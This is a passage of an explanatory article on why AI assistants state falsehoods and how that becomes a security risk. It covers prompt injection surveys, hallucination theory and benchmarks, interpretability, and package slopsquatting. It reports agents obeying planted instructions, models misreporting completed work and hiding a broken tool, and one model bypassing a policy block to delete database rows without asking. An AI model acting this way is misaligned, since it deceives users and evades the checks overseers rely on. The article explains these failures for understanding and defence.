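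The researchers then tested complete assistants on a real archive of company email, with one planted message per question. An assistant built on GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs, but ran a script that stole login keys in only 2% to 4%. When several GPT-4o agents divided up the work, the rate for the script rose to between 72% and 80%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code saw only a script from a trusted teammate, not the email that led to it. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer assistants may do much better. The result is still a warning to designers that dividing up a task can hide the information an agent needs to notice an attack.

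### Planted instructions on the public web

People are already planting instructions on real websites, but few of these instructions try to steal anything. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After they removed tutorials and news articles about the subject, 12,075 planted instructions remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had planted about 81% of these instructions themselves.

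Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and some instructions had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
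| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were aimed only at the developer's instructions to the model and four at other secrets. About 87% of all planted instructions were invisible to human visitors. Roughly two-thirds of the archived pages had contained a planted instruction a year earlier.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for pages in plain text, which removes signs that a passage was hidden, and 8% for small models given plain text. Commercial models followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials across all formats. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

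These figures don't measure harm. Following an instruction could mean something as minor as switching to German, and the models had no tools to steal data or delete files. The rates may also be low partly because most of the instructions were crude.

Google searched the same public archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or a great many.

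Both searches missed instructions that avoid familiar phrases. Khodayari and colleagues note that a security company's report, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, describes disguised injections on live websites. A site could also keep planted text out of a public archive by showing it only to AI visitors. Neither search covered private email, where researchers have demonstrated data theft from commercial assistants.

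## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

An assistant can also mislead its user when nobody has planted anything in the text it reads. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

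The paper traces such answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, learning to predict text produces some false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. The second stage could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the tests on which developers compete give more credit for a guess than for that admission. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

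### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof starts from a task that is easier than writing: looking at a finished statement and deciding whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as this kind of judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Software can accept the statements that the model finds likely and reject the rest. If the model makes many mistakes as a judge, it must also write false statements, at a rate of at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge:

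g ≥ 2m − |V| / |E| − δ.

- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- g is the share of the model's output that falls in E.
- m is the judge's error rate on a test. Half the test statements come from the training text, and half are false statements picked at random from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
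- δ is the difference between how often the model's own output lands above that threshold and how often the training text does.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a judge can make. One is accepting a false statement. In that case, the model gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to g as to m.

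The judge may also reject a true statement. Suppose 30% of the training text falls below the threshold. The judge rejects all of it, which adds 15 percentage points to m, since training text makes up half the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. True statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the 30% must be false.

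The same bound holds for answers to questions, if |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of false ones. Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true ones, so m is 0.5. With δ at zero, g is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

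The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, which favours the model because real data contain mistakes that it can copy. It also assumes a finite set of plausible statements and a clear line between valid and false ones. The proof doesn't depend on how the model is built. The bound is useful only when false statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. On a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, so even a judge that guesses at random leaves the bound at zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

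### Calibration

The last term, δ, measures a kind of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing can meet it by giving every statement the same probability, which makes δ zero.

δ should be small after the first stage of training. Developers adjust the model to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(x) over the training text, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose the model gives a probability above the threshold to 70% of the training text but only 60% of its own output. Slightly raising all the probabilities above the threshold, and lowering the others so that the total stays at one, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly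 the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment. Training that can make such a simple adjustment should therefore bring δ close to zero.

OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly, so the first stage of training would quickly change it.

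### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, it is possible to estimate the error rate by counting. Let N be the number of training examples. Let s be the singleton rate, the share of those examples that answer a question whose answer appears nowhere else in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

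g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays.

Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once. The second term is then about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. The theorem also describes a calibrated model that would get at most about 20% wrong, so 18% is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.9, which would make the bound useless.

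These errors involve people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. Birthdays that appear once needn't cause errors, since a model can memorise them, but they can be used to estimate how often people missing from the data will come up, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of the birthday notices read so far is about someone mentioned only once, about one in five of the next notices will probably be about someone new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so a guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

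Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already allows for them, and a calibrated model reproduces them about as often as they occur. But people write "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, so these examples contain little information about the gaps in the model's training data.

The theorem describes an idealised world in which every answer is random and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by other researchers largely support the predicted relationship. They also give examples of what the theorem doesn't explain. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented them, probably because a neural network stores titles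 less reliably than a database does.

Errors in counting letters also come from a weakness of the model rather than a gap in the data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and counted correctly.

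The invented meeting in Dana's summary is a different kind of error, because the client's email was in the context window. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received. The general bound covers both, but the singleton rate helps predict only factuality errors.

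### Tests that reward guessing

The second stage of training no longer aims only to imitate text, so it could teach a model to abstain, or say that it doesn't know. It does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. However, most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. On these tests, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance earns more on average than abstaining.

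Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers out of ten. Under its instructions, a fair answer with factual errors may get a 5 or 6, while "I don't know" may get only a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user.

These tests can influence a model even if developers never train on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and designs. One such test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy.

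The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If q is the chance that the answer is right, a guess earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. The guess with a 60% chance then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model does better by abstaining. The table gives the average score for guesses with three different chances of being right.

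| Threshold | Penalty | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

### Whether new grading would change the models

Some exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as have some hallucination tests. The new proposal is to tell the model about the deduction in the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to examine how this would change a developer's choices. As a simple safeguard, they had four models answer each question twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed.

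| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Score with stated penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no penalty stated, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but also lowered its accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but would adopt it for all four models if they used the stated penalty. The researchers didn't train any models under the new rule, so the experiment shows that the rule changes incentives, but not whether it would make models hallucinate less.

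Stating the penalty also did not make the models cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. To follow such a rule, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. Training under the rule might improve that estimate, but this has not been tested.

The size of the penalty for errors also matters. On a test of factual knowledge that deducts one point per error, Anthropic found that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on this test, but would score 7 points lower if each error lost three points. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Users rarely tell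 a model how sure they want it to be.

Better grading would also do little to reduce errors that aren't guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that models can repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is 95% sure of a popular myth would state it at every threshold in the table above.

Developers can reduce hallucination without new grading. Anthropic, for example, says Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. The argument for new grading is therefore that it would stop penalising such improvements. This seems sound, though nobody has shown how much difference it would make.

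### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They counted any mismatch between a model's answer and the correct one as a hallucination, and proved that no computable model can match every computable set of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues replied that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else.

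The two arguments are compatible because they define the problem differently. Xu and colleagues' definition requires a correct answer to every question, while the reply allows the system to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, takes the same position as the reply. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer.

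Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to every model, including those that abstain. If a model never states a falsehood, δ, the bound's miscalibration term, must be large wherever the rest of the bound is large. The model must therefore depart from the statistics of its training text, for example by abstaining much more often than people do in writing. This kind of miscalibration concerns only how closely the model matches that text. The model can still accurately estimate how likely it is to be right, and it must do so to abstain at the right times.

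The bound also applies to models that search the web, but search can lower it. A model that finds someone's birthday in a reliable source can tell the true date from the 364 false ones, so m falls. If the search finds nothing useful, the model has to guess or abstain, and ordinary grading still favours guessing. Search may not help with other errors, such as miscounted letters.

Avoiding every falsehood would make a model much less useful. For example, a system that answered only from a database and a calculator would be a very poor assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce the full range of valid text. A general assistant will therefore probably always make some false statements, but its developer can reduce them by having it answer fewer questions.

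### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal sign of what it knows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had internal features that led it to decline questions and were active by default. When a question named someone famous, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that responded to known names suppressed these default features, and the model answered. When the question was about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

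This mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper by other people. Apparently, recognising his name was enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model did not know the answer. This may explain some confident falsehoods about familiar people and subjects.

In other cases, a model answers confidently even though its own reasoning shows that it is unsure. Anthropic had software summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest concerning pattern was confident answers that the model's reasoning could not support. In one episode, the model was given a cube-folding puzzle. It noted in its private reasoning that the typical answer was B and settled on B without working it out. It then described to the user how the diagonals met at the cube's edges,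 as if it had checked them. Most of the cases Anthropic found involved mathematics.

Anthropic also looked for signs that never appear in the written reasoning. It used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation h, the numbers that Opus 5 computes at one token, into a short text z, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

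‖h − r(z)‖²,

where r(z) is the reconstructed activation. If the reconstruction is good, the text should contain much of the information in the activation, and researchers can read it.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that when Opus 5 invented facts, it represented the content internally as a fabrication. The model therefore seems to have had the information it needed to abstain. This fits the idea that training rewards guessing, though it doesn't show that the rewards caused the behaviour.

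The finding is preliminary because the activations came from an early version of Opus 5, mostly from transcripts that monitoring systems had already flagged as concerning. Anthropic gave no rate, so it is unknown how many of the released model's false statements come with such a sign.

The tool itself can also produce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions usually had the right theme but could get details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. A stronger reason for doubt is that good reconstruction of activations doesn't guarantee true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that began training with deliberately implausible descriptions, such as saying that a recipe was about dogs. The resulting tool reconstructed activations almost as well as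 the usual kind, but more than 99% of its statements were implausible.

Other methods can provide a check. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation and used it to alter the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The finding about fabrication would be much more convincing if a similar test supported it.

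### What this means for detection

Detecting falsehoods takes more than judging the tone of an answer. One option is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Two random guesses at a birthday match only once in 365 tries, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. This works less well for misconceptions, because a model may repeat the same one every time.

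A monitor could instead look for internal signs of fabrication. It would need access to the model's activations, which only the developer has for most commercial models. It would also miss falsehoods that the model represents as true. Anthropic describes a case in which a policy stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a database table, and the model used a workaround without asking the user. Just before it acted, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the deletion as already approved by the user. Such a monitor might well have missed this, but a search of the conversation would have found no approval.

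## How often deployed models are wrong, and what lowers the rate

How often a model states something false depends heavily on the task. A model that answers from memory goes wrong when it doesn't know a fact and guesses. When it summarises a document, it has the facts in its context window but may add to them or change them. When it answers from a web search, it can misread a good source, trust a bad one or cite a page that doesn't support the claim. An agent reporting on its own work may describe a test it never ran. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so a "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which task was measured and what counted as a hallucination.

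### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model can't search the web. It can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain, and its net score is

net score = % correct − % incorrect.

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

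incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

By this measure, a model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis (2025) made 600 of the questions public, and Anthropic uses those to test its models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a net score of 0.49 for Opus 5, which is 49 on the scale above. The rises over Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier, 11% in accuracy and 6% in hallucinations, are probably percentage points, because on the full set of questions Artificial Analysis put accuracy at 61% for Opus 5 and about 47% for Opus 4.8. That is a gap of 14 points, while a relative rise of 11% would have been only about five.

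A model that abstains less can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose a developer changes a model only by making it more willing to guess. The model then answers 17 more questions out of 100, 11 correctly and six incorrectly.

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 30% |
| After | 61 | 21 | 18 | 40 | 54% |

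Accuracy can rise by 11 points without the model learning anything, so these two changes alone can't show that Opus 5 knows more than Opus 4.8, though it may well. Anthropic found that Opus 5 abstained at a rate closer to that of Mythos 5 than to that of earlier Opus models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a 50% hallucination rate for Opus 5 and likewise attributed it to the model answering more often when unsure. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5 got about 24% of the questions wrong, and the 50% rate doesn't mean that half of its answers were false.

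Net scores have improved quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 33, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on the harder set, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers in this table is accuracy minus net score.

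| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Fable 5.2 (harder set) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 got more questions right than Fable 5.1 and half as many wrong, which extra guessing can't explain. The difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 looks more like a change in willingness to answer. Anthropic found the same pattern in Mythos, the version of these models for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had about the same net score.

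Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in December, at 4%, so they got at most 4% of all the questions wrong, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Neither was among the top three on net score, so neither can have got more than about two-thirds of the questions right. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 43, while a model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate that got 60% of the questions right would score about 55.

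Comparing scores from different publishers is risky. Anthropic reports 49 for Opus 5 and 57 for Mythos 5.1, while Artificial Analysis reports 37 for Opus 5 and 43 for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. The prompts, the graders or Fable's extra safeguards might explain the gaps. The choice of questions probably doesn't, because models scored almost the same on the public and private questions in the newer set.

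### Summaries of a given document

Being good at recalling facts helps a model much less when the facts are already in the context window. Vectara's leaderboard tests this by having models summarise documents and using an automatic detector to find statements that the documents don't support. CodingFleet's blog post *AI model hallucination rates 2026* lists Vectara rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did better than GPT-5.5 on recall, where Artificial Analysis gave them net scores of 26 and 20. The Vectara figures are second-hand and the models are several releases old, so they are better evidence of how the two skills differ than of how current products perform.

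Anthropic runs a test closer to the case of Dana's mail assistant, which invented a meeting. In an automated audit, two AI investigators each put every model through about 2,100 scenarios. One measure, input hallucination, covers a model inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of a file, a tool's output or an earlier user message. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models. The audit scores how common or severe the behaviour is out of ten, so Dana can't use it to work out how many summaries in a thousand will contain an invented meeting.

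### Answers from search

The most useful figures for ordinary use come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with the release of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI measured errors in answers to real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
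| GPT-5, standard version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By these figures, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Only about one answer in 21 had a major error, so most of the mistakes were minor.

Journalists found far more problems in answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers,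 largely because of poor sourcing.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI counted false claims across all kinds of questions, many of them presumably easy, while the journalists asked only about news and also marked down answers for poor attribution. News also changes quickly, so a statement that was true last month can be wrong today. All of these assistants now run on newer models, so the 45% may not reflect the current rate.

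OpenAI's 2026 results are mostly comparisons between its own models. In August OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for false claims. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

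GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on this again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged, especially at the fastest settings. Astra was also less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so error rates should be much higher than in normal use. Users also can't work out how many errors remain from a relative improvement alone. A 60% cut leaves 4 wrong answers in 100 if there were 10 before, but 20 if there were 50.

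### Reports of completed work

False reports by agents are harder for a user to notice, because people use agents to avoid doing the work themselves. OpenAI tests for false reports with coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, such as claiming it finished or checked something when it didn't. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the model gets a question that needs a web search, but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

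GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on slightly updated versions of both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported coding work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol and concealed the broken search nearly 16 times as often. OpenAI ran the original tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour.

OpenAI reran 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol to estimate its behaviour on real work, and had an automated judge read the model's reasoning. The judge flagged a minor problem in 14.8% of tasks, down from 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but concealed uncertainty and deception were among the kinds that fell most. Employees at an AI company may not be typical users.

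Anthropic has reported large improvements as well. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card, summaries of coding work were dishonest 4.6% of the time for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims of completion in Anthropic's audit than earlier models. In another test, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a small program and a dataset with a planted flaw, such as missing values or broken measurements that the program treated as zeros. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time. The flaws were obvious, so this doesn't show that it would notice a subtle error in a long project.

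A model can also state a falsehood because a developer tells it to. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow a developer's instructions to assert, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its private reasoning, it acknowledged that the claim was false but judged that it would do little harm.

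### Invented cases in court

Court records are the best public evidence of what happens when people rely on invented facts. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

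The count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. It also rises when judges and opponents check citations more carefully, even if models are improving. Many of the people involved had no lawyer, and decisions often don't identify the model, which may have been an old or free one. The database does show that people keep submitting invented cases to courts years after the first scandal, although looking up a citation takes only a few minutes.

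### Search and citation checks

Search helps most with facts that a model hasn't learned or that have changed since its training. Models that can search still vary in reliability. Across the four in OpenAI's 2025 chart, all of which could browse, the share of answers with a major error ranged from 4.8% to 22.0%. Much depends on how well a model uses what it finds. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* attributes some of the model's gains to better use of sources. On financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Search also takes time, costs money, and exposes the model to any instructions that a stranger has planted on the pages it reads.

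Software can check whether a cited case or article exists by looking it up in a database, which would have easily caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lookup would miss a real case that the model has misdescribed, because finding that error requires reading the case and comparing it with the claim. The journalists' study counted misleading attributions as a sourcing problem even when the source was real.

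Artificial Analysis has built this second kind of check into a legal test it runs with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 tasks, and the latest version compares each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A law firm could apply the same rule to its own drafts, but it would have to pay for checking them against the source documents.

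### Abstaining and confidence scores

A model can avoid many errors by answering less often, though most benchmarks reward guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues' full SimpleQA results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how much abstaining can help.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning version | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Per 100 questions, the newer model made 49 fewer errors than o4-mini and gave only two fewer correct answers. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But it left half of the questions unanswered, and more than half of its answers were still wrong. The models differ in other ways too, so training to abstain may not explain the whole gain.

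A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The system withholds answers that score below a threshold, which the developer can raise to make the system more cautious. Having a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree is a rough version of this. On SimpleQA, this method removed about four of GPT-5's errors for each correct answer it lost, but it doubled the number of model runs. That is worthwhile for a question about a drug dose, but perhaps not for a trivia question.

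Thinking for longer seems to help models less with recall. On the harder version of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 scored 64, 65 and 67 at its three highest effort settings. On the older version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check the first one's answers and flag claims that look false. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the right ones. Of the 875 answers that pass, 20 are wrong, an error rate of about 2.3% instead of 10%. The checker has also held back 45 correct answers, and somebody has to review all 125 that it flagged. If the checker catches only half of the wrong answers, the error rate among those that pass is about 5.5%.

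The gain therefore depends on how many of the first model's errors the checker can detect. Another copy of the same model is a convenient checker, but it may be lenient toward answers from its own model family. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 scored bad transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them, though only by 0.1 points out of ten. Shared mistakes are probably a more serious problem, since a model that has learned a popular myth as fact is unlikely to flag it in another model's answer. A checker with web access, like the one OpenAI uses for grading, can compare a claim with outside sources instead of relying on the same faulty knowledge.

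## How false output becomes a security weakness

Checking a model's answer against an outside source works only if the source is reliable, and an attacker can sometimes change the source to match the model's mistake. This happens in programming, where models recommend software that doesn't exist and anyone, including an attacker, can then publish software under that name. False output can also waste the time of a system's defenders or lead an agent to do something nobody approved, and sometimes an attacker planted the falsehood.

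### Registering the names that models invent

Programmers use packages, bundles of ready-made code that they can download and install from a public registry with a single command. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews a new publisher's first upload. Installing a package can run any code its publisher put in it.

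When a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a malicious one under that name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. To find such names, the attacker asks the model many programming questions and notes which recommended packages don't exist. If a programmer later gets the same recommendation and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

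In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names in total.

An attacker has to publish the package before the victim asks, and so needs to know which of these names will come up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. Suppose 1,000 programmers ask the same question and 2% of them install the recommended package without checking. If the model gives the same invented name every time, one free upload brings the attacker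 about 20 installations, while a name that never came up again would bring none. Real programmers word their questions differently, so names probably recur less often in practice than in this test.

Asking a model the same question twice tends to expose a guessed birthday, because the answer often changes, but it would miss an invented package name that the model gives every time. Random sampling is not the main cause of invented package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that always choosing the likeliest token cut the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%, and that retrieval helped more.

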